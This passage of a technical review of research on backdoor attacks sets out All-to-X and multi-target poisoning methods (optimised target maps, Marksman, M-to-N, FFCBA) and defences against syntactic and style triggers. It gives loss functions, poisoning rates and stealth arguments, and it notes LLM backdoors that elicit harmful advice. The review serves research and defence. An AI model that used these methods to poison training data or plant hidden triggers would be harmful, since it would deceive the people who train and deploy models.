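The input-aware image attack passed a cross-trigger test, in which a pattern made for one image usually failed on another. Li and colleagues didn't run this test on the dynamic sentence attack, although they could easily have done so by swapping the continuations of two comments. The swapped continuations would probably still trigger the backdoor. A classifier that sees both a comment and its continuation could in principle learn whether they belong together, but the training data contained no mismatched pairs with correct labels, so the classifier only needed to recognise patterns typical of the generator's text.

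*AdvBDGen* comes closest to such a test, with a single prompt asking how to undermine employees. The trigger written for it was "to their self-esteem". The backdoored model also gave harmful advice when the phrase was "to their tasks" or "to the workplace", but not when it was "to cars" or "to affect their confidence". The last phrase suits the prompt, so the model may have needed both a relevant phrase and a noun after "to". With only one answer per phrase, however, these differences could be due to chance.

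Prefixing each of the 512 test prompts with a phrase written for another prompt would properly answer the question. This test has no obvious equivalent for full paraphrases and synonym substitutions, because their trigger is part of the wording and can't be moved to a different text.

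## All-to-X attacks with one trigger and many target classes

Most of the attacks described so far aim for the same result on every triggered input, either one class or one kind of reply. An All-to-X attack changes the target map G so that the model's output class depends on the input's true class. It works with any kind of trigger, from a white square to a pattern computed for each image.

### The definition and its two extremes

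Suppose a classifier f has K classes, numbered from 0 to K − 1. The attacker applies the same trigger function T to inputs of every class and wants the model to satisfy

f(T(x)) = G(y)

for an input x with true class y. X is the number of different values that G takes. In other words, G divides the K classes into X groups and gives each group its own target class. Wang and colleagues require the trigger to stay the same for all targets, so that the target depends only on y. One-to-N attacks also have several targets, but they use a different trigger for each one.

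When X = 1, the attack is all-to-one, and G(y) is the same class for every y. When X = K, it is all-to-all, and each class is the target of exactly one class. Most all-to-all experiments use the cyclic map

G(y) = (y + 1) mod K,

which sends each class to the next one and the last class back to the first. The order of the classes is usually arbitrary. CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically, so the cyclic map sends airplanes to "automobile", automobiles to "bird" and cats to "deer". For values of X between the extremes, Wang and colleagues drew random maps as their baseline.

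The attacker has to choose G before training. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) points out that this limits all-to-all attacks as much as all-to-one attacks, because each input can only go to one predefined target. If G sends cats to "deer", the attacker can't later use the trigger to make the model classify a cat as "frog".

### Recognising the class before redirecting it

Because the model has to recognise a triggered image before it can redirect it, an All-to-X attack's success rate has a rough ceiling. Let C(y, z) be the share of triggered inputs of class y that the model takes for class z. If the model always notices the trigger and then applies G perfectly, its success rate on class y is

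success(y) = Σ C(y, z), summed over every z with G(z) = G(y).

An attack with one target class can succeed whatever class the model recognises in the triggered image, so its maximum success rate is 100%. An all-to-all attack succeeds only when the model recognises the image's true class, so its maximum success rate is the model's accuracy at recognising triggered images. If the trigger barely changes the image, that accuracy should be close to clean accuracy.

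The published results for input-dependent triggers fit this well. The table gives percentages for the input-aware attack, WaNet and LIRA. Nguyen and Tran ran the input-aware experiments and the first four WaNet experiments, and Doan and colleagues ran the LIRA experiments. *Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the CIFAR-100 result for WaNet, as a comparison for its own attack.

| Attack | Dataset (classes) | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | Success, all-to-all | Success, one target |
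|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | MNIST (10) | 99.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.5 | 93.2 | 99.3 |
| Input-aware | GTSRB (43) | 98.9 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| WaNet | MNIST (10) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 99.9 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.4 | 93.4 | 99.6 |
| WaNet | GTSRB (43) | 99.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| WaNet | CelebA (8) | 78.7 | 78.6 | 99.3 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-100 (100) | 74.5 | 74.1 | 99.6 |
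| LIRA | CIFAR-10 (10) | 94 | 94 | 100 |
| LIRA | Tiny-ImageNet (200) | 58 | 59 | 100 |

All-to-all success is close to clean accuracy in almost every row, even where clean accuracy is low. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIRA's success rate falls from 100% with one target class to 59% with all-to-all targets, but the model's clean accuracy is only 58%. The number of classes matters less than how well the model can tell them apart. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, both attacks succeed about 98% of the time.

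WaNet on MNIST is the main exception, at 3.5 points below clean accuracy. That model also misclassified 5.7% of the digits with a noisy warp, compared with 1.8% for the one-target model. It may not have reliably distinguished the trigger warp from the noisy ones.

Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack also provides more direct evidence that the model recognises the class first. They degraded the CIFAR-10 test images by smoothing them or reducing the number of colours, and measured clean accuracy and attack success again:

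| Change to the images | Clean accuracy, one target | Success, one target | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | Success, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | 99.32% | 94.49% | 93.16% |
| Light smoothing | 69.30% | 99.61% | 68.37% | 66.63% |
| Heavier smoothing | 35.24% | 99.67% | 34.76% | 35.29% |
| Colour depth of 3 bits | 85.81% | 98.76% | 86.56% | 85.38% |
| Colour depth of 1 bit | 22.87% | 89.94% | 28.22% | 25.18% |

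The single-target attack kept working on smoothed images that the model could no longer recognise, while the all-to-all attack's success rate fell almost exactly as far as clean accuracy did. The trigger evidently survived the smoothing in both cases, but the all-to-all model could not pick the target class without first recognising the image's true class.

The triggers remained specific to their images. Cross-trigger accuracy with the all-to-all map was 94.34% on MNIST, 89.40% on CIFAR-10 and 94.29% on GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was slightly higher than with one target.

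### Putting the target into the trigger

An attacker can get past the ceiling by finding each image's target class instead of leaving that to the model. Zhao and colleagues noticed that all-to-all attacks reached 99% on GTSRB only because models classify its images so accurately. In their attack, Impart, the attacker looks up each image's true class y, works out the target G(y), and adds a faint hint of the target class to the image.

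To make the hint, the attacker first trains a surrogate model g, a stand-in for the victim, on clean data. For each image, the attacker then searches for a small change δ that minimises

L(g(x + δ), G(y)) + γ · ‖δ‖₂ + ‖ΔE₀₀(x + δ, x)‖₂.

The first term is the surrogate's classification error with the target as the correct label. The second, weighted by γ, limits the size of the change, and the third limits the colour difference a person would perceive. The victim model then trains on the altered images with their target labels. The attacker can modify the training data and schedule but doesn't need to know the victim's architecture.

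On CIFAR-100, with 10% of the data poisoned, Impart's all-to-all success rate ranged from 77.07% to 92.94% depending on the surrogate, although clean accuracy was only about 75%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the success rate was 74.09% and clean accuracy was 59.28%. Zhao and colleagues also tested adversarial perturbations on models that appear to be unpoisoned, since their clean accuracy matches that of the clean models. These perturbations produced the intended all-to-all target only 14.30% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2.86% on CIFAR-100, so the victim's training on poisoned images probably accounts for most of Impart's success.

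Impart fits the definition of All-to-X only loosely, because its trigger varies with the target. The victim model can get the target at least partly from the hint, instead of deriving it from the true class.

### When poisoned examples are scarce

The ceiling set by clean accuracy can't explain how badly All-to-X attacks do at low poisoning rates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 0.2% means 100 altered images, or 10 per class if the attacker spreads them evenly. At that rate, Wang and colleagues' white square succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target, 50.7% with five, and 43.8% with ten. The clean model's accuracy was 91.7%, so an all-to-all attack could in principle have done about twice as well.

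With one target, the model learns a single association from all 100 poisoned images, but with ten targets it has to learn ten separate associations from about 10 images each. The nearly 5,000 clean images per class may also make these associations harder to learn, because they share every feature with the poisoned images except the small square.

Poisoning more data closes most of the gap. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, the baseline attack succeeded 81.7% of the time with two targets and 75.9% of the time with ten. Adding targets therefore mainly increases the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs and has much less effect on the success rate the attack can eventually reach, at least on a dataset the model classifies well.

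A faint trigger needs more altered images. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) altered 300 images per class for most triggers in its all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, but 1,500 for the faint WaNet trigger. If the 1,500 is also per class, it is 30% of the training set. With a single target class, WaNet needed 900 images per source class.

### How Wang and colleagues choose the map

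Wang and colleagues suspected that cyclic and random maps made the attack harder than necessary. An attacker can't find the best map by training a model for each one, because ten classes allow about 3.5 billion maps even if no class may map to itself. So they looked for properties that would make a map easy to learn, and chose two. Classes that share a target should resemble each other, because the model can then separate the groups with simpler boundaries. Each target should look very different from the classes sent to it, so that the model doesn't confuse them.

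Their method finds such a map in four steps:

1. Train a surrogate model on the original dataset.
2. Run the images of each class i through the surrogate and average their features (the numbers the network uses to represent an image). The result is the position vector Pᵢ. The distance between two classes is d(i, j) = ‖Pᵢ − Pⱼ‖₂.
3. Divide the K position vectors into X groups with K-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points together.
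4. Assign a different target class to each group so that the total distance between classes and targets is as large as possible.

The last step maximises

Σ d(j, G(j)), summed over all classes j,

with the groups from step 3 held fixed. Simply giving each group its most distant class may not work, because two groups may have the same most distant class. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two sets at the best total score, solves this exactly. Wang and colleagues computed the averages from triggered images but found that clean ones worked about as well.

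Suppose there are four classes whose position vectors lie on a line, with cat at 0, dog at 1, car at 9 and truck at 10, and the attacker wants two targets. K-means puts cat and dog in one group and car and truck in the other. The attacker then adds up the distances from each group to every possible target:

| Group | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {cat, dog} | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 10 + 9 = 19 |
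| {car, truck} | 9 + 10 = 19 | 8 + 9 = 17 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The best map sends {cat, dog} to "truck" and {car, truck} to "cat", for a total distance of 38. A poor map might send {cat, car} to "dog", for a distance of 1 + 8 = 9, and {dog, truck} to "cat", for 1 + 10 = 11, which totals only 20. To choose the target under the poor map, the model also has to separate cats from dogs, which lie next to each other, while under the best map it only has to tell animals from vehicles.

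The ceiling formula gives another reason the grouping helps. If the model mistakes a cat for a dog, the good map still sends the image to "truck" and the attack succeeds, whereas the poor map sends it to the wrong target.

### Results with optimised maps

Wang and colleagues compared their maps with the baseline on three datasets, at several poisoning rates, using the white square. These are the average gains in attack success, in percentage points:

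| Dataset (classes) | Few targets | Half as many targets as classes | All-to-all | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 5.2 (X = 2) | 9.2 (X = 5) | 5.8 (X = 10) | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 25.8 (X = 10) | 17.5 (X = 50) | 5.7 (X = 100) | 16.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | 22.0 (X = 20) | 14.0 (X = 100) | 6.4 (X = 200) | 14.1 |

The gains are largest when the dataset has many classes and the classes form fairly few groups. Wang and colleagues explain that a random map can be good by luck with only ten classes, but hardly ever with a hundred or more. Another probable reason is that mistakes within a group don't harm the attack. Suppose a model misclassifies 25 of every 100 images from a hundred classes. If the attacker divides the classes at random into ten groups of ten, only about one mistake in eleven will stay within the right group, so the attack can succeed on at most about 77%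 of images. If similar classes share a group and 15 of the 25 mistakes stay inside it, the maximum rises to 90%. An all-to-all map doesn't have this benefit because each class forms its own group.

The poisoning rate also matters more than the averages show. On CIFAR-10 with five targets and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the optimised map reached 73.0%, compared with 50.7% for the random map in the earlier experiment. This gain of about 22 points is more than twice the average for five targets. On Tiny-ImageNet with 0.5% of the data poisoned, neither kind of map worked.

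Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within half a percentage point of a clean model's in every setting. Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, describe their work as the first to improve All-to-X attacks systematically. Impart had already raised all-to-all success in 2024, but by changing the trigger rather than the map.

### Grouping, distance and the surrogate

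Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of their method, the grouping and the choice of distant targets, by replacing each in turn with a random choice on CIFAR-100, with 2.5% of the data poisoned. With 20 targets, random groups lowered attack success by 23.84 points, while random targets lowered it by only 0.83. With 100 targets, grouping has no effect, and random targets lowered success by 7.09 points. So grouping produces nearly all of the gain when there are few targets, and the choice of distant targets matters mainly when there are many.

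Wang and colleagues also checked whether their two properties predict attack success among random maps. On CIFAR-10, they generated 200 random maps with two targets and scored each by its silhouette coefficient, which is high when the classes in a group are close together and far from the other group. The correlation between this score and attack success was 0.514. For all-to-all maps, the correlation between total distance and attack success was 0.416. Grouping quality therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success, and distance for about a sixth. They say the second correlation is not statistically significant. By the usual 5% standard, that would be true only if they had tested fewer than about 23 maps, so the evidence for the distance rule on CIFAR-10 is thin.

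Other results support the same conclusion. With ten targets and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the cyclic map had a success rate of 75.9%. Two of the three distance measures tested raised the success rate by only 1.5 and 1.9 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. The third, which was adopted, raised it more.

An attacker who only supplies data may not know what kind of network the victim will train. Wang and colleagues built maps for CIFAR-10 with five targets, using three network designs and two training algorithms for the surrogate while keeping the victim the same. Across 25 comparisons, success stayed within 3.28 points of the result with a matching surrogate, and in 18 it differed by less than one point. One would expect this if every competent network places cats nearer to dogs than to trucks.

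The test varied the surrogate's design, but every surrogate was trained on the same dataset as the victim. An attacker who contributes 100 images to a large private collection wouldn't have the rest of it. A public dataset with the same classes might work instead, since the method only needs a rough idea of which classes are similar, but the experiments don't test this.

### All the triggers were fixed

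None of these experiments with optimised maps used a trigger that depends on the input. Besides the white square, Wang and colleagues tried a square of random pixels, a pattern in the four corners, and either faint random pixels or faint waves over the whole image. The optimised map beat the random one with each of these triggers on CIFAR-10 with five targets.

Wang and colleagues report success rates of about 90% for the three local patterns and less than 80% for the two that covered the image. They give the poisoning rate as 0.1% but probably mean 1%, because in their other experiments the white square had a success rate of 73.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.2% and 87.7% at 1%. They suggest that the patterns covering the whole image did worse because they interfere with the features the model needs to recognise the true class.

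If that explanation is right, it also applies to input-dependent triggers that alter the whole image, such as WaNet's warp or LIRA's noise. These triggers came close to clean accuracy in the all-to-all experiments, but the attackers altered far more of the data, 30% of the images in WaNet's case. An optimised map should help these triggers too, because it depends on the classes and not on the trigger, but whether it would make them effective with only 0.2% of the images altered is an open question.

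### The attacker's choice of target

An optimised map may not produce the errors an attacker wants. The street-sign attack by Gu and colleagues was dangerous because it would make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit. An algorithm that picks targets by distance doesn't account for which errors are dangerous. If the surrogate places the two signs close together, the algorithm will avoid pairing them and may assign the stop sign a harmless target.

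Grouping restricts the attacker further because all the classes in a group share a target. An attacker who wants stop signs to be classified as speed limit signs would have to accept the same target for every other class that K-means groups with stop signs.

Wang and colleagues reply that an attacker can fix the essential pairs first and let the algorithm choose the rest. This is easy to do, but they report no experiment with it and leave it to future work. The fixed pairs would also not benefit from the distance rule.

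In the ablation on CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, random targets worked nearly as well as optimised ones, so an attacker who kept the groups could probably choose their targets fairly freely. With 100 targets, random targets did about 7 points worse. A deliberately chosen target that closely resembles the source class might work less well than a random one, because random targets are usually neither very close to the source class nor very far from it.

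Gu and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks from untargeted ones, which succeed whenever the model misclassifies a triggered input. For an attacker who wants any error, the success rate of an All-to-X attack understates the harm, because an image assigned to the wrong target class is usually still misclassified.

### Whether the errors look natural

Wang and colleagues also argue that spreading errors over several classes makes an attack look more like a model's natural mistakes, and therefore harder to detect. Their own method weakens this resemblance, because a clean model confuses classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, and the optimised map is designed to avoid such pairs.

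The maps they publish for CIFAR-10 make this clear. They give one for every number of targets from two to ten, and in all nine of them both cats and dogs go to some kind of vehicle. The all-to-all map consists of five swaps:

| Class | Swapped with |
|---|---|
| Airplane | Dog |
| Automobile | Deer |
| Bird | Truck |
| Cat | Ship |
| Frog | Horse |

Four of the swaps pair an animal with a vehicle. The fifth pairs two animals, because CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and only four vehicle classes. A person would be more suspicious if the model called a cat a ship than if it called the cat a dog.

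Some of the published groups are less sensible than the method's description suggests. With three targets, one group contains airplanes, deer, horses and trucks, and another contains automobiles, birds, frogs and ships. K-means can produce a poor division from an unlucky starting position, which may have happened here.

Distributed errors look more natural to a defender who only counts how often the model outputs each class. Triggered inputs inflate one count when there is a single target, while an all-to-all map leaves the counts unchanged if equal numbers of triggered inputs come from every class. But a defender who also knows the true classes would notice that the errors on ships all go to "cat", whereas natural errors are more scattered. Wang and colleagues do not compare their attack's errors with a clean model's.

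The poisoned training data may also be easier to spot. In a label check like the one by Turner and colleagues, a cat labelled "truck" should look more suspicious than a cat labelled "dog", so the optimised map could make the check more effective. Wang and colleagues' stronger argument for stealth is that many defences assume a single target that the model learns easily. That argument holds whether or not the errors look natural.

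### Why text classifiers leave little room for many targets

The syntactic and style attacks on classifiers nearly all use datasets with very few classes. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), for example, uses SST-2 and HSOL, which have two classes each, and AG's News, which has four. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) uses SST-2, OLID and AG's News. Both papers use one target class per dataset.

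With two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, the only All-to-X attack that changes every label swaps the two, so the attacker has no map to optimise. AG's News has four topics and only nine all-to-all maps that change every label, compared with 1,334,961 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The gains on images were smallest on the dataset with the fewest classes, so an optimised map would probably achieve little on AG's News.

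Some text datasets have more classes. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) uses DBPedia, a dataset of descriptions in 14 classes such as companies, athletes and villages. The paper's word-trigger results for DBPedia also use a single target class, "Plant". DBPedia could be a starting point for testing All-to-X attacks on text.

Triggers that rewrite the text would face a further problem, because the model would have to recognise the original class from the rewritten version. A paraphrase that loses the meaning would lower the maximum success rate of an All-to-X attack, whereas in an all-to-one attack it does not reduce the success rate and may even raise it. In You and Lowd's study, students could seldom recover the intended sentiment from syntactic paraphrases of film reviews, and a classifier would hardly do better. Triggers that add text and leave the original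 intact, such as the generated continuations that Li and colleagues used, would suit an All-to-X attack better.

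## Attacks that let the attacker choose the target at test time

An All-to-X backdoor lets an attacker make the model misclassify a photograph of a cat only as the class that G assigns to cats. Other attacks use a different trigger for each target class, so the attacker can choose whether the model classifies the same photograph as a frog or a truck.

Researchers call both kinds of attack "multi-target", although they differ in what determines the target. In an All-to-X attack it is the input's true class. In the attacks described here, the trigger function also takes the class c that the attacker wants, and the goal is

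f(T(c, x)) = c

for any image x and any c among the targets. A paper's title may not reveal which kind it means. *A Multitarget Backdooring Attack on Deep Neural Networks* uses a single trigger pattern, and the original image determines which of several targets the model outputs, so the attack is closer to All-to-X.

### One patch at several strengths

Xue, He and colleagues proposed the one-to-N attack in 2020. The attacker changes the pixels in a small square at the bottom right of an image, and each strength of change is a separate trigger with its own target class. The model has to learn to recognize how strong the change is as well as where it is.

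The number of targets stays small, probably because the strengths become harder to tell apart as the attacker adds targets. *Marksman Backdoor* puts the limit at four. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) re-created the attack with four targets, without access to the original code. This version succeeded 99.6% of the time on MNIST, 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on GTSRB.

In *FFCBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) poisoned 20% of the data and averaged the attack's success rate over every class in the dataset. The average was 42% to 58% on CIFAR-10, depending on the victim model, but only 6% to 10% on Animals90, which has 90 classes. It is unclear whether the low averages come mostly from triggers that failed or from classes that had no trigger.

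A later attack from Xue's group, *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), hides the trigger in one of the image's colour channels. The channel used (red, green or blue) determines the target, so the attacker can choose between only three targets.

### Marksman's generator

An attacker can target every class by giving each one its own patch. Doan, Lao and Li, who had all worked on LIRA, tried this in *Marksman Backdoor* and found that it needed too much poisoned data. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the patches worked 48.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on T-ImageNet, where 200 targets shared the poisoned images. Poisoning 50% raised success on T-ImageNet to 95.1% but lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points.

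Their own attack, Marksman, replaces the separate patches with a generator g that takes an image and the desired class:

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x).

No pixel may change by more than a small limit ε, set to 0.05. Salem and colleagues' c-BaN had already given a generator the target class as input, but the generator's trigger was a small visible square.

The classifier and the generator train together. The classifier's weights minimise

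Σ L(f(x), y) + α · Σ L(f(T(c, x)), c),

where L is the classification loss. The first sum covers clean images and the second covers triggered ones, each with a target c that differs from its true class. The weight α balances the two. The generator's weights minimise

Σ L(f(T(c, x)), c) − β · ‖g(c, x)‖₂.

The first term rewards patterns that make the classifier predict c. The second, weighted by β, rewards larger patterns, because the generator might otherwise change only a few pixels. This term and the limit ε together produce a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

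Training updates the classifier at every step, but updates the generator that supplies its triggered images only after each pass through the data. Doan, Lao and Li found that this made training more stable, and that constantly changing the generator slowed training down.

They tested each image with the trigger for every class except its own. These are the results in per cent with 10% of the data poisoned:

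| Dataset (classes) | Clean accuracy | Success, Marksman | Success, separate patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 98.3 | 100 | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.3 | 100 | 48.7 |
| GTSRB (43) | 97.9 | 99.7 | 37.6 |
| T-ImageNet (200) | 57.5 | 99.9 | 0.3 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Marksman succeeded at least 99.7% of the time for every target class in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

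The main advantage of putting the target into the trigger is that the model evidently doesn't need to recognise the image. On T-ImageNet, Marksman's success rate is far above the model's clean accuracy, whereas LIRA's all-to-all attack did no better than about clean accuracy.

Some of that success may not come from the backdoor. Doan, Lao and Li suspect that training the generator resembles the search for adversarial perturbations, which can fool a clean model too. Their main results don't include a clean model's predictions on the triggered images.

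Marksman assumes an attacker who controls training, but its generator, once trained, also works without that control. Doan, Lao and Li froze the generator, used it to poison a dataset and trained new classifiers on that data. The attack succeeded at least 99.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.5% on GTSRB, even when the new classifier had a different architecture.

### One cat photograph under both attacks

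Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a cat and two backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first has the ten-target All-to-X backdoor published by Wang and colleagues, which maps cats to "ship". The second has a Marksman backdoor.

| Answer the attacker wants | All-to-X | Marksman |
|---|---|---|
| "Ship" | Add the white square | Generate the pattern for "ship" |
| "Frog" | Not possible with a cat; needs a photograph of a horse | Generate the pattern for "frog" |
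| "Dog" | Not possible with a cat; needs a photograph of an airplane | Generate the pattern for "dog" |

The All-to-X attacker can make the model assign this photograph to only one wrong class, while the Marksman attacker can choose any of nine. Adding targets to the All-to-X map wouldn't change this, because each class would still have only one target.

Blurring the photograph can also affect the two attacks differently. If the blur makes the first model mistake the cat for a dog, the white square will probably produce "airplane", the target for dogs, but the Marksman pattern for "ship" should still produce "ship" as long as the pattern is intact.

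### Several hidden pictures for each target

Hou and colleagues designed the M-to-N attack to give the attacker the same choice of target without control over training. The attacker picks N target classes, takes M training images from each, and uses greyscale copies of them as triggers. To make the model classify a stop sign as "speed limit", for example, the attacker hides a greyscale picture of a speed limit sign in the stop sign image.

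Three networks train together to hide the pictures:

- An embedding network combines an image with a trigger picture and returns an image that looks like the original.
- A recovery network tries to extract the trigger picture from the result.
- A discriminator tries to tell the altered images from clean ones, which pushes the embedding network to hide the picture better.

The attacker then spreads the M × N triggers evenly over the poisoned images and labels each image with the class of its hidden picture. Any one of the M pictures is enough to activate the backdoor for its class, so a defender who destroys one trigger leaves the others working.

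On CIFAR-10, attacks with one to five targets and either one or ten triggers per target succeeded 98.2% to 100% of the time against one victim model and 93.6% to 100% against another. On ten ImageNet classes, attacks with one trigger per target succeeded 94.2% of the time with four targets and 97.2% with five.

Without the recovery network and the discriminator, the attack succeeded only 11.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 with four targets, presumably because the embedding network embedded too little of the trigger in the image for the victim model to learn it. Adding the recovery network raised success to 99.4%. On ImageNet, the same attack succeeded 94.2% of the time with greyscale pictures and 52.7% with coloured ones.

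Hou and colleagues describe the attack as effective against multiple targets with as little as 2% of the data poisoned, but they tested different poisoning rates with only one target. Their method, as described, also can't target every class, because it hides the pictures only in images from outside the target classes. If every class were a target, no images would remain to poison.

### Correct labels for every target

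One-to-N, Marksman and M-to-N all give poisoned images the wrong labels. When the labels are correct, the model can easily ignore the trigger, as Turner and colleagues found with a single target. Yin and colleagues tried to extend two clean-label attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT, to many targets by changing the random seed, but the average success rates were only 11.1% and 15.3%.

Their own method, FFCBA, uses a generator that takes an image and a class and returns noise. It trains against a surrogate model, and the aim is to make the noise a stronger sign of the class than the image's natural content. There are two versions:

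- **FSBA** (feature-spanning) first damages an image by adding exaggerated fine detail from another image, which makes the surrogate less likely to recognise it. The generator then learns noise that makes the surrogate recognise the original class again.
- **FMBA** (feature-migrating) learns noise that makes the surrogate assign images from other classes to c. It then fine-tunes the noise on images that really belong to c.

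In both versions, one loss term penalises the surrogate's classification errors. A second pulls the surrogate's internal representation of the altered image towards the average for class c, so that the noise for each class is consistent enough for a victim model to learn. A third limits visible changes, though FMBA drops it during fine-tuning.

The attacker uses a generator to add noise for the correct class to a few training images and leaves their labels unchanged. At test time, the attacker gives the generator any image and the class they want the model to output.

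Both versions succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, Animals90 and a 100-class version of ImageNet with 0.4% of the data poisoned, or about 20 images per class on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. These tests used a ResNet18 surrogate and two victim architectures.

FSBA depends more than FMBA on knowing the victim's architecture. When the surrogate was a vision transformer and the victim a DenseNet, FSBA's success on the ImageNet classes fell to 62.1%. FMBA stayed above 99% in all the published combinations, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the larger and more varied set of images its generator learns from.

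They also tested FMBA's noise on models without a backdoor. On the ImageNet classes, noise made with a ResNet18 surrogate produced the chosen class 29.7% of the time on a clean VGG19 and 27.3% on a clean DenseNet, so poisoning added about 70 percentage points. It might add less on a ResNet18 victim, because the generator trained against that architecture and its noise would probably fool a clean ResNet18 more often.

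### Scaling to thousands of targets

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) suggests that the attacker can choose among far more classes without poisoning much more data. The attack controlled models with up to 6,000 classes by poisoning 0.15% of the training set. Learning the trigger for one class made a model more susceptible to the triggers for others, so an attacker who designs the triggers together can use fewer examples of each.

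For such an attack, *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates a faint trigger for each target, using a graph network that models relationships between classes. On ImageNet-1K, the attack reached up to 91.3% success with poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, which is about 2,000 of the 1.28 million images, or two for each of the 1,000 classes. An attack with many targets evidently doesn't need many poisoned images per target, although Wang and colleagues' baseline all-to-all attack did poorly with ten per target.

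### How the attacks compare

The table gives published results from different experiments, so small differences in success mean little.

| Attack | Triggers | What determines the target | Control of training | Poisoning rate | Success as targets increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-X | One | The input's true class | Not needed | 0.2% | CIFAR-10, baseline maps: 87.8% with one target, 43.8% with ten |
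| One-to-N | One patch at N strengths | The attacker's choice of strength | Not needed | 20% in Yin and colleagues' test | CIFAR-10: 87.4% with four targets in one study, 42% to 58% averaged over ten classes in another |
| Marksman | A pattern for each image and target | The class given to the generator | Assumed, but a finished generator works without it | 10% | 99.7% to 100% on datasets with 10 to 200 classes |
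| M-to-N | M pictures for each of N targets | The attacker's choice of picture | Not needed | 2% was enough with one target | CIFAR-10: 94% to 100% with one to five targets, across two victim models |
| FFCBA | Noise for each image and target | The class given to the generator | Not needed, but FSBA needs a similar surrogate | 0.4%, with correct labels | At least 99.3% on datasets with 10 to 100 classes |

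Attack success also does not measure the loss of clean accuracy, which can vary between studies. When Yin and colleagues ran Marksman on the 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell by 7.2 points with ResNet18, compared with at most one point in the original experiments at the same poisoning rate.

Marksman, M-to-N and FFCBA compute each altered image from the original, so the attacker normally has to change the digital file before the model receives it. This makes some of the proposed uses doubtful. Hou and colleagues imagine an intruder who opens several managers' offices by fooling a face-recognition lock, but the intruder would first need access to the camera's pictures. Even then, ordinary processing could damage the trigger. Saving the altered CIFAR-10 images as JPEGs at a quality setting of 75 lowered M-to-N's success with four targets from 99.7% to 47.7%. An All-to-X attacker who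 uses a plain square cannot choose the target at test time, but might be able to stick the square on the object itself, as Gu and colleagues did with a Post-it note in their single-target attack.

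## Defences against syntactic and style triggers

A defender can act on each input before it reaches the model, on the training data, or on the trained model. The earliest defences for text looked for suspicious words. They miss most syntactic and style triggers, which are easier to detect with methods that examine how a model represents a text or what it writes.

### Filtering suspicious words

ONION deletes words that make a text less fluent. Qi and colleagues tested it in *Hidden Killer* on three models and three datasets, and Qi and colleagues did the same in their study of StyleBkd. These are the average drops in attack success, in percentage points:

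| Study | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Syntax or style |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Killer* | 49.1 | 34.0 | 1.2 (syntax) |
| StyleBkd | 66.9 | 45.5 | 0.8 (style) |

Deleting one or two words from a paraphrase, as ONION does, leaves its clause structure or word choice in place. Against BERT on SST-2, ONION even raised the attack success rate of the tweet-style trigger from 72.30% to 77.37%, perhaps because some of the deleted words expressed the sentiment.

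An attacker who controls training can also make a fixed-sentence trigger harder to filter. Qi and colleagues used StyleBkd's extra loss, which trains the model to detect poisoned texts, in the fixed-sentence attack on the same model and dataset. After ONION filtering, the attack succeeded 47.69% of the time, up from 30.92% without the extra loss. The model had presumably learned to respond to what remained of the sentence.

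ONION does no better against style triggers in prompts for generative models. Wei and colleagues used it to flag suspicious inputs and caught 78.5% to 83% of those with a rare word, but only 0% to 11% of those in one of their six styles. It flagged 1.5% to 3% of unaltered inputs, so for most styles it did no better than chance. The restyled prompts were often more fluent than the originals. Instructions in the Structure style had an average perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for unaltered ones. A filter that also flagged unusually low perplexity might catch some restyled prompts, but it would also flag well-written prompts from ordinary users.

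RAP and STRIP, two other input filters, change a text's words and check whether the model's prediction responds unusually. When You and colleagues tried them against texts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in a biblical style, neither lowered attack success by more than 1.6 points on any of four datasets. ONION also failed, but in the same experiment it failed against rare-word triggers on AG's News too, where the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time without ONION and 79.8% with it. Its failure against the rewritten texts is therefore weaker evidence that the rewriting itself defeats ONION.

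### Rewriting the whole input

If the trigger is spread over a sentence, the defender can rewrite the sentence. Qi and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on SST-2. The first was back-translation through Chinese, which Kallima later used as a trigger. The second used SCPN, the attacker's own paraphraser, to put every sentence into the common template S(NP)(VP)(.), a plain statement. The results for BERT, in per cent, were:

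| Measure | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | Common template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
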